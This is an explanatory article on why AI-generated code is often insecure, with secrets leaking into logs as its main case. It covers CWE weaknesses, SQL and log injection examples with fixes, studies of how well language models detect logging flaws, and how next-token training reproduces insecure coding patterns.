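# Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code and Why Secrets End Up in Logs

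## Code models, secrets and software weaknesses

AI-generated code is program text written by a language model, from one line that completes what a programmer was typing to an entire application. Much of it works, but a good deal of the working code is insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models and found that the newest write safer code than their predecessors, though every model family still produces working programs that fail a security test. A single line of code can cause one of the simplest security faults, in which a program copies a password into its log, the running record of what it is doing.

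### How a language model writes code

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Software first turns the text into a sequence of integers, each standing for one entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text.

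At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. If the code so far ends with `logger.info("Login failed for %s", `, probable continuations include `username`, `user` and `email`, but `password` also has some probability. The probabilities come from training, first on predicting the next token of existing text and later on example answers and rewards. The basic procedure has no separate step that checks whether the finished line is safe. Many current models write out some reasoning before the code, and that reasoning may cover security, but it is also generated token by token.

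Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one run can handle, input and output combined. A fact about a program can affect the model's output only if it is in that window or if training left some trace of it in the model. Coding tools differ widely in what they put in the window.

A completion model fills in code at the programmer's cursor. Early versions of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, gave the model only the code before the cursor. GitHub (2023) describes two ways its engineers gave the model more context. "Fill-in-the-middle" added the code after the cursor. The second method added fragments from files open in neighbouring tabs, which raised the rate at which users accepted suggestions by a relative 5%. The engineers found that a very low threshold for including a fragment worked best, because even a poor match helped more than none.

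A chat model answers a request in ordinary language. It receives the user's message plus whatever the surrounding software adds. In Copilot's chat, according to GitHub, this can include open files or data from the repository (the project's stored files). Someone who pastes a question into a general-purpose chat window may supply no project files. Chat models are also surprisingly bad at code completion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists their usual failures as inserting text in the wrong place, repeating code before the cursor and overwriting code after it.

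A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits a whole project. The model receives a request and either answers or requests a tool, such as a command that prints a file. The software around the model runs the command, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of these calls. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to another such agent, the agent can access the project's files and recent history of changes, and can run any command the user could run in a terminal. Agents do have wider access than the inline assistants that the guide says "only see the current file", though some completion tools have also drawn on open tabs since 2023.

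An agent can open the file where a project sets up its logging, but if it never does, it has no more information about that file than a completion model does. Long sessions also fill the context window, and the software then replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the session, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the agent loads every time.

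### Secrets and logs

A secret, or credential, is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password. An API key works like a password for a program that calls another company's service. A private key lets its holder decrypt or sign data. A session cookie is a string that a website gives to a browser after login so that the user need not type the password again, and a thief who copies it can often skip the login. Programs have to handle these values. A login function, for example, receives the password and holds it in a variable next to the username.

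A log is the record that a program writes of what it is doing. Programmers need it because they are usually not watching when something breaks. They put logging statements into the code, and each statement, as Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Logging*, describe it, typically has a severity level, a message and some variables that supply the details. Here are two in the programming language Python:

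```python
logger.info("User %s logged in", username)
logger.debug("Login request: user=%s password=%s", username, password)
```

When the program runs, it replaces each `%s` with the value of a variable. The first line records who logged in, and the second also records the password in plain text.

The words `info` and `debug` are log levels. Sajip's *Logging HOWTO*, the tutorial for Python's logging module, lists five in rising order of severity. Debug is for detail that matters only when someone is diagnosing a problem, and info confirms that things are working. Warning marks something unexpected, error means the program could not perform some function, and critical means it may be unable to continue. Python logs only messages at or above the chosen level. The default is warning, so neither line above would write anything unless someone lowered the level. The info level would include the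 first line, and debug would include both.

That setting is often outside the file that contains the logging statement. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends in its secure Python guide that teams manage it for the whole service or deployment rather than in individual code files. The developer who writes a debug line therefore may not control whether it takes effect.

A secret in a log matters more because the log usually doesn't stay where the program wrote it. *Logging Architecture*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, describes the usual route. The program writes its messages to standard output, the same channel that an ordinary `print` command uses, and the system saves them in a file on the machine. A small program on each machine then forwards the file's contents to a separate central store, where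 people can search the logs of every program at once. The store is separate so that engineers can still read the logs after the machine that produced them has crashed, which is when they want them most.

A password that the program needed for a fraction of a second can end up in several places and stay there for months. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* points out that these places have different retention periods and access rules, and that people with access to the central logging platform are often not authorised to see the information that ends up there. Other software also reads logs, for purposes that Yuan and colleagues say include performance analysis, system monitoring and security auditing. The Home Office warns that anyone who finds a login token or an application's secret in a log can use it to impersonate users and gain privileges. Deleting the line of code that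 logs the secret prevents new leaks but doesn't remove the copies already stored.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and working code

Security engineers distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that someone can exploit, harming the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, writing passwords to a log is a weakness, and it results in a vulnerability when a particular product's log exposes its administrator's password to every user of the machine.

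MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which has more than 900 numbered entries. The example for beginners in MITRE's *New to CWE* is CWE-798, which covers credentials that a programmer has typed directly into the source code, where administrators cannot change them. MITRE's *CWE-532*, "Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File", covers secrets in logs. Its real cases include a product that stored administrator credentials in a log that anyone on the machine could read, and another that wrote the password for a private key to a build log, the record of how a program was assembled. In a related weakness, CWE-117 or log injection, an attacker sends input with hidden line breaks and the program logs it unfiltered, which creates forged log entries that look genuine.

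Code can have a weakness and still do exactly what its author wanted. Take a service in which each user keeps a list of items, and a function that looks up an item by name. It sends its request to the database in SQL, the usual language for database queries, and builds that request by joining strings:

```python
def find_item(db, user, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user +
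             "' AND name = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function passes three tests that a programmer might write for it. In the first, Alice searches for her lamp and gets it. In the second, she searches for something she does not own and gets nothing. In the third, Bob also owns a lamp, and it does not show up in Alice's results.

Now Alice types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quotation mark after the `x` closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The query now ends in `AND name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'` always equals `'a'`, so the condition is true for every row in the table and Alice receives everybody's items. This is SQL injection, and MITRE's *CWE-89* describes the same attack. On databases that accept several commands at once, the attacker can also append one that deletes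 the data.

The standard repair is a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the values apart:

```python
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?",
                      (user, name)).fetchall()
```

The database now treats whatever Alice types as a name and never as a command. The three tests give the same results for both versions. A fourth test with an item called "O'Reilly" might have exposed the difference, because the apostrophe ends the string too soon in the first version and breaks it. A logging line that leaks a password usually causes no such failure. The login function still returns the right answer for every username and password, while the leaked password sits in a log file that the tests never open.

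Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* that functional errors show up as failed tests or crashes, while a vulnerability can stay hidden until someone exploits it. Their study therefore counts a program as secure only if it passes all its functional tests and no attack on it succeeds. The first condition matters because a program that does nothing could otherwise count as secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues apply a similar standard and report the functionality-security gap, which is the share of programs that pass the functional tests minus the share that pass both the functional and the security tests.

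### How researchers find weaknesses

One of the two main ways to look for a weakness in code is static analysis, which examines the code without running it. MITRE explains that static analysis tools typically model the program's data flow, the route a value takes through the program, and then look for dangerous routes from a "source", where data enters, to a "sink", where it reaches something outside. In `find_item`, the source is the text that Alice types, which goes into `name`, then into `query`, and then to the sink, `db.execute`. In the login example, the route runs from the password field to the call to `logger.debug`.

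Static analysis is quick and can cover code that rarely runs, but it finds only what its rules describe. Santos de Moura and colleagues recount an early check of programs written by GitHub Copilot. The static analyser CodeQL found the target weakness in about 18% of the samples, while people who read the same code found it in about 74%. Static tools also raise false alarms, because code that resembles a dangerous pattern can be harmless when it runs.

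A dynamic test runs the program on a chosen input, often an attack, and observes what happens. For the search function, a tester would submit Alice's malicious string and see whether the search returns Bob's lamp. For a suspected leak, the tester could log in with a made-up password and then search the log for it. A positive result is hard to dispute, but a negative one is weaker evidence because it covers only the inputs tried and the settings used. For example, a test with the logging threshold at info would miss the debug line above. Any figure for how often generated code is vulnerable depends partly on the method used to find the vulnerabilities.

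Advice against logging secrets is easy to find. MITRE says: "Do not write secrets into the log files." Its page on SQL injection repeats the warning for passwords. OpenSSF's guide shows a login function that logs the password, then a corrected version that logs only the username. The Home Office advises keeping session tokens, API keys and application secrets out of logs. Developers train code models on enormous amounts of public text, which almost certainly includes pages like these. That text also includes a great deal of ordinary open-source code, and Siddiq and colleagues observe that models learn both secure and insecure practices from it. A current model will answer no when asked whether a program should log passwords. Why, then, would a model trained on most of the public security advice write code that leaks a password?

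## Vulnerabilities that depend on context, with logged secrets as the main case

Secrets end up in logs partly because a programmer or model can't always tell from a variable's name whether it holds one. The rule against logging passwords is easy to apply to a variable called `password`, but many logging statements print something with a vaguer name, such as `request`, `config` or `user`, whose contents at runtime depend on code elsewhere.

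### Local and context-dependent vulnerabilities

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, call a vulnerability context-dependent when a reader cannot tell from the function alone whether it exists. The same idea applies to a piece of code as small as a single line. The code is context-dependent if the same text causes a vulnerability in one realistic program but not in another. It is local if it causes a vulnerability in all such programs or in none.

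This line has a local vulnerability:

```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Websites usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is hard to reverse, so that a stolen database does not reveal the passwords themselves. MD5, an old hash function, is so fast that an attacker with the stolen hashes can test billions of guesses a second. The line itself shows that MD5 is being used to hash a password, and no surrounding code would make that a good way to store one.

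If the variable is called `data` instead, it is less clear whether the call is a vulnerability. MD5 is fine for spotting duplicate photos in a cache, but not for telling a genuine contract from a forged one, because an attacker can prepare two different files with the same MD5 value. In Python, the programmer can add `usedforsecurity=False` to the call to state that the hash has no security purpose. A reader then doesn't have to guess, but still has to trust that the statement is true.

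A missing check can also look like a local mistake when code elsewhere makes the check unnecessary. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad et al., 2022) gives an example from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One OpenSSL function calls `app_malloc` to request a block of memory and immediately writes to that block. If `app_malloc` returned a null pointer when the allocation failed, the write would crash the program. The researchers' analysis tool flagged the line, and they proposed adding a check. An OpenSSL developer replied that this was a false positive, because `app_malloc` does not return if the allocation fails. The line looks like a textbook error, but it is context-dependent because whether it is a bug depends on the body of `app_malloc`.

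By the same strict definition, the `find_item` function that joins strings into a database query is context-dependent too, because nobody could attack it in a program where every caller passed fixed text. But the parameterised version is at least as good in every program, so a programmer can choose it without looking at the callers. Logging has no equally easy replacement. The closest alternative is to print only fields known to be harmless, which requires knowing the fields and leaves out some of the detail that engineers wanted from the log.

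Risse and colleagues measured how often a function alone is enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours studying 300 functions that three popular research datasets labelled as vulnerable, along with the patches that had changed them. Only 151 contained a real vulnerability. In all 151 cases, the researchers needed information from outside the function, most often the behaviour of another function or the range of arguments that callers could pass. For example, one function divides by a number called `num_splits` and crashes only if some caller can pass zero. The team then took 90 functions labelled secure and, for 82 of them, constructed a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

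A result of 151 out of 151 probably overstates how often vulnerabilities depend on context. The datasets consist mainly of C code, where many flaws are memory errors that depend on the size of something defined elsewhere. When a check could have gone either in a function or in its caller, the researchers also counted only the function as vulnerable, which builds dependence on the caller into the sample. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a lower figure in *Graph Is the Verifier*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions and a summary of each confirmed defect, and asked whether the function alone was enough to judge if it was vulnerable. The answer was no in 99 cases (71.7%). This figure could be too low, because having the defect described in advance may make a function look more self-explanatory than it is.

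Researchers have nevertheless reported high scores for programs that detect vulnerabilities one function at a time. Risse and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and on one of the datasets it scored 0.86 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. A detector can evidently score well on such a test by learning which words tend to appear in functions labelled vulnerable.

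### One logging statement in two programs

The following function sends a request over the web. If the request fails, it logs the request's headers and passes the error on.

```python
def send(request):
    try:
        response = session.send(request, timeout=2)
        response.raise_for_status()
        return response
    except requests.RequestException:
        logger.error("request failed: %s", request.headers)
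        raise
```

Headers are labelled pieces of information sent with a web request, such as the format the sender wants for the response. Logging them is reasonable because a wrong header is a common reason for a server to reject a request.

The first program that uses `send` is a health check, which contacts a service every few seconds to see whether it is still running:

```python
ping = requests.Request("GET", url,
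                        headers={"Accept": "text/plain"}).prepare()
send(ping)
```

When the service is down, the log receives this line:

```
request failed: {'Accept': 'text/plain'}
```

The second program fetches a customer's invoices from a billing service that requires a login:

```python
query = requests.Request("GET", url,
                         headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}).prepare()
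send(query)
```

Now a failure produces this:

```
request failed: {'Authorization': 'Bearer 4f9c1e7a'}
```

A bearer token is a string that a service accepts from whoever presents it, so anyone who copies this one from the log can read the customer's invoices until the token expires. The function `send` is identical in both programs, and someone who reads only that function cannot tell which of the two log lines it will write. One developer could write `send` for the health check, and another could cause the leak a year later by importing it into the billing client, without changing the logging statement.

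The most obvious thing to check is what `request.headers` contains, which does not depend on the caller alone. If the health check's `url` has the form `https://user:password@host`, Python's `requests` library moves the username and password into an `Authorization` header, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. Experienced teams have shipped similar bugs. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-3888* describes one in Undertow, a web server for Java programs. When a request failed, Undertow logged the whole object that represented the exchange with the client, including credentials in plain text. *CVE-2022-24757* (Keshri, 2022) reports that Jupyter Server, the software behind a popular kind of web-based notebook, logged the user's login cookie and other headers by default whenever an internal server error occurred.

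The log level in production determines whether the program writes the message. Error messages are above Python's default threshold, so the line in `send` will write to the log almost everywhere. Other leaks appear only at the debug level. GCVE's *CVE-2025-27391* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how the message broker Apache ActiveMQ Artemis logged all the values of certain settings, including passwords, when an administrator enabled debug messages for one component. Kafka, another messaging system, had a similar leak in the part that connects it to databases and cloud storage. According to the Apache Kafka bug report, administrators could stop the leak by setting that component's level to info or higher. Raising the threshold enough to silence `send` would also discard nearly all the program's error reports.

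The harm from a logged secret depends on who can read the log. For the Artemis leak, GCVE suggests restricting the log to trusted users until the administrator can install the fixed version. Logging a cookie was riskier in Jupyter because people could read the logs without administrator rights. By MITRE's definition, both programs had the weakness CWE-532 regardless of who could read their logs.

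Finally, redaction may remove the token before the program writes the message. In Python, a team can attach a filter that edits each log message first, and a suitable filter would make the billing client print `{'Authorization': '***'}`. But the filter has to recognise the secret, and one that looks for `Authorization` will miss a key sent in an `X-Api-Key` header. A team can also change the object that goes into the log. An Apache Kafka report proposed a password type whose printed form hides the value, so that the same logging statement becomes safe without being edited.

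The logging statement shows only one of these facts, its own severity level. A coding agent with access to the whole repository could also find the callers of `send` and any redaction filter, but often not the production log level or the list of people with access to the log, because teams tend to keep those outside the code.

Static analysis has the same difficulty. CodeAnt AI, a commercial analyser, has a rule called *log-request-headers*. Its documentation warns that headers may contain login tokens or session identifiers, and tells the developer to review what the program logs. The rule can match the line in `send`, but a person still has to work out whether the code is the health check or the billing client.

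### Hard-coded secrets, log injection and memorised secrets

Three other problems are easy to confuse with logged secrets. The first is a hard-coded credential, CWE-798. The billing client would have one if its author had typed `"Bearer 4f9c1e7a"` into the source code, where everyone with access to the code could read it. The usual fix is to load the token from outside the program when it starts. This doesn't keep the token out of the log, because `send` prints it wherever it came from. A hard-coded credential is also much easier to spot because the secret is in the source code, whereas a program with CWE-532 may have no secret in its source.

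In log injection (CWE-117), an attacker submits data that corrupts the log. MITRE's *CWE-117* gives the example of a web page that expects a number and logs any input it cannot parse as one. An attacker submits `twenty-one%0a%0aINFO:+User+logged+out%3dbadguy`, in which `%0a` stands for a line break, and the log then contains a false entry saying that a user called "badguy" logged out. Removing line breaks and other control characters from the input prevents this but leaves bearer tokens readable, and masking the tokens does not stop forged entries. A server that logs the headers it receives may need both fixes, because headers can carry tokens and Apache Logging Services, which maintains the Java logging library Log4j, lists headers among the data that users may supply.

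People who classify vulnerabilities also mix these up. GCVE has an entry for a version of the error-tracking product Sentry that leaked a superuser's credentials into the log at the info level. The entry lists CWE-117 and CWE-312 (storing sensitive information unencrypted) but not CWE-532. The count of 2,005 vulnerabilities that GCVE's *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File* lists under CWE-532 is therefore incomplete.

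Developers sometimes publish real keys by accident, and those keys end up in training data, where a model may memorise one and later reproduce it in its output. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) is about this problem. It harms the key's owner, who may have no connection with the program the model is writing. A logged secret, by contrast, is usually one the model has never seen, such as the billing client's token, which does not exist until a customer logs in.

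### Logging flaws in real projects

Yuan and colleagues built the most detailed collection of logging flaws so far. They drew up a classification from 16 research papers, 13 CWE entries and 19 published vulnerabilities. Then they searched public issue trackers and found 949 reports about logging. After removing those that were unclear, unresolved or unrelated to security, they had a dataset of 101 issues from 63 projects, which they named SecLogging. Two of the researchers independently assigned each issue to one of four categories and ten patterns.

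| Category | Issues | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Improper redaction or masking | 43 | missing masking 36, faulty masking 7 |
| Sensitive information exposure | 38 | credentials 20, users' private data 11, configuration data 7 |
| Insecure log storage and access control | 13 | unsuitable log level 10, log injection 2, publicly accessible log 1 |
| Error and exception messages | 7 | exception text 5, stack traces 2 |

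Missing masking is by far the most common pattern, but the categories overlap. A password logged without masking is both an exposed credential and a case of missing masking, and the researchers had to choose one. A few of their choices are odd. The only case labelled a "publicly accessible log", KAFKA-698, concerns the store where Kafka keeps its users' messages. Kafka's developers call that store a log, but it is not a record of what the program is doing.

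SAMZA-589 is closest to the `request.headers` example. Apache Samza processes continuous streams of data, and each job has a configuration, which may include passwords for other systems. In Apache Samza's *Need a way to flag sensitive information in Config*, the developer Tommy Becker reported that Samza showed the full configuration both in its logs and on a web page. Yuan and colleagues trace this to a method called `toString`, which Java uses whenever a program prints an object:

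```java
public String toString() {
    return map.toString();
}
```

Here `map` holds every setting and its value. The method does what Java programmers expect, and a statement that logs the configuration also looks ordinary. The password is in a file that a Samza user wrote. Becker proposed a naming convention for sensitive settings, perhaps the prefix "sensitive". Samza would then be able to recognise from a setting's name that it should hide the value, provided that users followed the convention.

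In HIVE-9994 the project already had redaction. Apache Hive answers database-style queries over very large collections of data, and a query can contain confidential values. Yuan and colleagues reproduce the relevant code, which in simplified form does this:

```java
perfLogger.PerfLogBegin(..., command);                 // logs the raw query
plan = new QueryPlan(command, ...);                    // stores the raw query
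queryStr = redactor.redactQuery(plan.getQueryStr());   // masks a copy
```

They describe the flaw as an ordering problem, in which the logging call runs before the redaction. The original report, Apache Hive's *Hive query plan returns sensitive data to external applications*, describes a different leak, in which other applications retrieved the unmasked text of the query plan and logged it themselves. The code allows both leaks because it redacts only a copy. A reader who searched the file for a call to `redactQuery` would find one and might conclude that the queries were safe.

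Twitter made the same kind of mistake with its users' passwords in 2018, before language models wrote much of anyone's code. Dissent (2018), in *Do you have a Twitter account?*, reprinted the company's statement of 3 May 2018. Twitter normally stored only a hash of each password, but it had found a bug that "stored passwords unmasked in an internal log". Lennon, writing for the trade site SecurityWeek, quotes the statement's explanation that the program wrote the passwords to the log before it had finished hashing them. Twitter found the error itself, removed the passwords and saw no sign that anyone had misused them, but it still asked users to consider changing their password on every service where they had used it.

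KAFKA-4056 shows how redaction can fail on an unexpected input. Kafka had code to mask passwords in its settings, but a separate method warned about settings that Kafka did not recognise and printed their original values. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an administrator who mistypes the name of a password setting, so Kafka does not recognise it and logs the value. In the original report, Apache Kafka's *Kafka logs values of sensitive configs like passwords*, the name was spelled correctly. A program had supplied the password for an encrypted connection while using an unencrypted one, where the setting did not apply. The log then contained `ssl.truststore.password = foobar`, followed by a warning that this was not a known setting. Jaikiran Pai, who filed the report, pointed out that the warning would be just as useful with only the setting's name. He accepted that only people with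 access to the log could see the password, but said his organisation's rules still forbade logging it.

### How well models found the flaws

Yuan and colleagues also gave the 101 issues to eight language models. Each model had to decide whether a piece of code had a logging security problem, name the category and pattern, and propose a repair. The table shows the percentage of issues each model categorized correctly when given only the code.

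| Model | Exposed information | Redaction | Storage and access | Error messages | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 87.2 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.5 | 7.5 | 20.0 | 71.4 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 28.6 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 71.8 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.4 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
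| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32b | 30.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.9 |

Every model did far better on exposed information than on redaction. Among the individual patterns, the models correctly labelled 30% to 75% of the exposed credentials, but only 3% to 25% of the cases of missing masking. Qwen3-32B correctly labelled one of the seven cases of faulty masking, and the other seven models labelled none correctly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models handle concrete flaws better than flaws that require reasoning about a missing mechanism.

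These models were already old or small when the study came out in 2026. They date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers chose GPT-4.1-nano, the only closed model, mainly because it was cheap. So the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. If a model had answered "this exposes a password" for KAFKA-4056, the study would have counted the issue as missed because the category was wrong. The percentages in the results table imply that 39 of the 101 issues counted as exposed information, one more than in the classification. A program that always answered "exposed information" would therefore have scored about 39% overall. Only three of the eight models did better, the best by three percentage points.

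DeepSeek-V3's repairs suggest that it detected more issues than its score shows. Working from the code alone, it proposed a repair for all 101 issues, and the researchers judged 84 of the repairs effective, but it had named the right category for only 42 issues. If the two results are comparable, the model effectively repaired at least 42 issues that were scored as detection failures. The researchers judged the repairs by reading them, so some might not work in practice.

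In further tests, the models received a general explanation of the security patterns, the description from the original bug report, or both. The description helped most, raising DeepSeek-V3's overall score from 41.6% to 52.5%, although Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with it. Providing both texts often worked less well than the description alone. DeepSeek-V3's best result on exposed information is 87.2% in the paper's results table. The introduction gives it as 85.7%, which is the table's figure for error messages.

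None of these additions gave the models more of the project's code, such as the callers of a function or the file that sets up redaction, so the study does not test whether a model could use that code. Adding it may not be enough, because *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that naively adding context did not overcome the limits of judging one function at a time.

The researchers also scored detection only on the 101 flawed pieces of code in SecLogging, leaving out the developers' corrected version of each. The scores therefore measure missed problems but not false alarms. A model that flagged every logging statement, including the one in the health check, would lose no marks for doing so.

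## What next-token prediction and later training reward

Language models write insecure code partly because most of their training does not reward security. Training on existing text rewards a model for predicting what a programmer wrote next, whether or not the code was safe. Post-training, the later stage, rewards answers that people approve of or programs that pass tests, and a leaked password often affects neither the approval nor the test results.

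### The loss and the frequencies it reproduces

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a quantity called the loss. For a text made of the tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the loss is

```
L = − Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})
```

Here p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.6.

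This formula doesn't measure what the code does when it runs. Suppose a training file contains the leaking login line from earlier, and the model is given the line up to `logger.debug("Login request: user=%s password=%s", username,`. The next token is `password`, which is easy to predict from the message. A model that gave most of its probability to a masked value would have a higher loss, even though its code would be safer.

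The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. To see why, take a context that occurs N times, and let q_v be the fraction of those times that token v comes next. If the model gives v the probability p_v, these N positions add the following to the loss:

```
− N Σ_v q_v log p_v  =  N [ − Σ_v q_v log q_v  +  Σ_v q_v log(q_v / p_v) ]
```

The sum containing only q depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The sum containing q_v / p_v is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q. Because log z is never greater than z − 1, the divergence is at least Σ q_v − Σ p_v, taken over the tokens that occur, which can't be negative. The divergence is zero only when p_v equals q_v for every token. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the conditional frequencies of its training text, meaning how often each token follows each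 context.

Suppose the training text contains 100 similar contexts that end in `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_`, of which 80 continue with `ECB` and 20 with `GCM`. Both are modes of AES, a standard encryption method. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and patterns in the data stay visible. GCM hides those patterns and also detects tampering.

| Probability the model gives to `ECB` | Total loss over the 100 cases |
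|---|---|
| 0.01 | 368.6 |
| 0.50 | 69.3 |
| 0.80 | 50.0 |
| 0.95 | 64.0 |

The ideal predictor assigns the insecure call a probability of 0.8. A model that nearly always predicted the secure mode would have about seven times the loss.

How often the insecure call appears in generated code also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, 80% of the programs will use ECB. If it always takes the most likely token, all of them will. Many systems fall between these two by using a temperature T between 0 and 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.2, odds of 4 to 1 become 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and ECB appears 99.9% of the time. Generated code can therefore be less secure than the code the model trained on. It can also be more secure. If 80 of the 100 contexts had continued with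 GCM, always taking the most likely token would have produced GCM every time.

A program involves many such choices. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a program contains ten independent choices and the model makes each one securely 95% of the time, the program is secure only about 60% of the time.

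Real models only approximate the ideal predictor. Long contexts almost never repeat exactly, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and which ones it treats as similar depends on what it has learned. If the context doesn't include the callers of `send`, the ideal probability of `request.headers` in the function's logging line is an average over all the programs where such a function appears, including health checks and billing clients.

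### Trained on insecure code, therefore writes insecure code

People often explain insecure output by pointing to the training data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes that a model trained on public human code "reproduces the insecurity of that corpus". As evidence, Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs in which nine models made broadly the same errors. Shared training data would explain that pattern, but so would shared training methods that ignore security. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

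1. Public code contains many vulnerabilities.
2. Training makes a model reproduce how often each continuation appears in that code.
3. When someone uses the model, the frequencies that apply are those of insecure code.
4. Post-training leaves those frequencies roughly as they were.

Public code contains vulnerabilities. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe the training data for OpenAI's original Codex models, which are distinct from the current coding agent of the same name. They collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They then removed files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of the filters they list checked for security.

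But public code also contains repairs. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that researchers usually build vulnerability datasets from security fixes published on GitHub, each of which supplies the flawed code and the patched version. How much of this code a model sees depends on how its developers collected the data. A copy of each project's current files would include the patched version but perhaps not the flawed one. The training text also includes security advice. Training on the advice "never use ECB" raises the probability of `ECB` after "never use", so a model can learn that ECB is insecure without becoming less likely to write it in an ordinary program.

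Mathematically, an ideal predictor reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and larger models come closer to that ideal. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of Codex models on code held out of training fell in proportion to N^−0.13, where N is roughly the number of parameters. At that rate, a model ten times as large has about 26% less loss. In the AES example, a larger model would get closer to giving `ECB` a probability of 0.8, and the loss would not push that probability towards zero.

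The premise about which frequencies apply is much weaker, because those frequencies depend on the prompt. Suppose 25 of the 100 AES contexts include a comment about detecting tampering, and 18 of these continue with GCM and 7 with ECB. Of the other 75, 2 continue with GCM and 73 with ECB. The ideal predictor trained on all 100 then gives ECB a probability of 0.28 when the comment is present and 0.97 when it is absent.

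This effect appears in current tools. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with two prompts. The first was to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified. The second was to write code that was both functional and secure, and it did not name any weakness.

| Prompt | Functional | Secure | Both, first session | Both, in at least one of five sessions |
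|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the function | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| Functional and secure | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% | 91.7% |

Mentioning security made the code more secure but less functional, and the share that was both secure and functional rose by only about one percentage point. With the functional prompt, four more sessions barely helped, and the code for six tasks was insecure every time. This is what one would expect if the insecure solution was by far the most likely one for those tasks and checking that the code worked gave the agent no reason to change it.

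A model can also supply the security context itself. Yan and colleagues prompted models to list a task's security risks before writing the code. Insecure output fell by only 1.9% on average, but by 12.4% for GPT-4o, the model that benefited most. These self-generated hints worked best when they named the relevant weakness and explained how it could arise in that task. Some smaller models did slightly worse with their own hints. GPT-4o had evidently learned some relevant information that it did not use when the prompt did not mention security, but the low average suggests that unused knowledge explains only part of the problem.

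The first three premises support only the narrower conclusion that, before post-training, a model tends to write insecure code about as often as people did in similar contexts, and that a low temperature makes it favor the more common choice even more. The insecure choice can be the more common one when, for example, a library's defaults are insecure.

### The Codex experiments of 2021

Chen and colleagues tested the original Codex models for insecure settings in code that used encryption. They wrote five prompts asking for RSA keys or AES encryption and collected about 30,000 samples from models of different sizes. They counted a sample as clearly insecure if it used AES in ECB mode or an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits (RSA encryption is weaker with shorter keys). They chose these criteria because cryptographers agree on them and a program can check them. Code that passed could still have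 had other flaws.

Models of every size often chose clearly insecure settings, with no robust trend in the rate over a tenfold range in the number of parameters. Larger Codex models were much better at writing working code, however. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the 300-million-parameter Codex model solved 13.2% of the problems in one attempt and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%.

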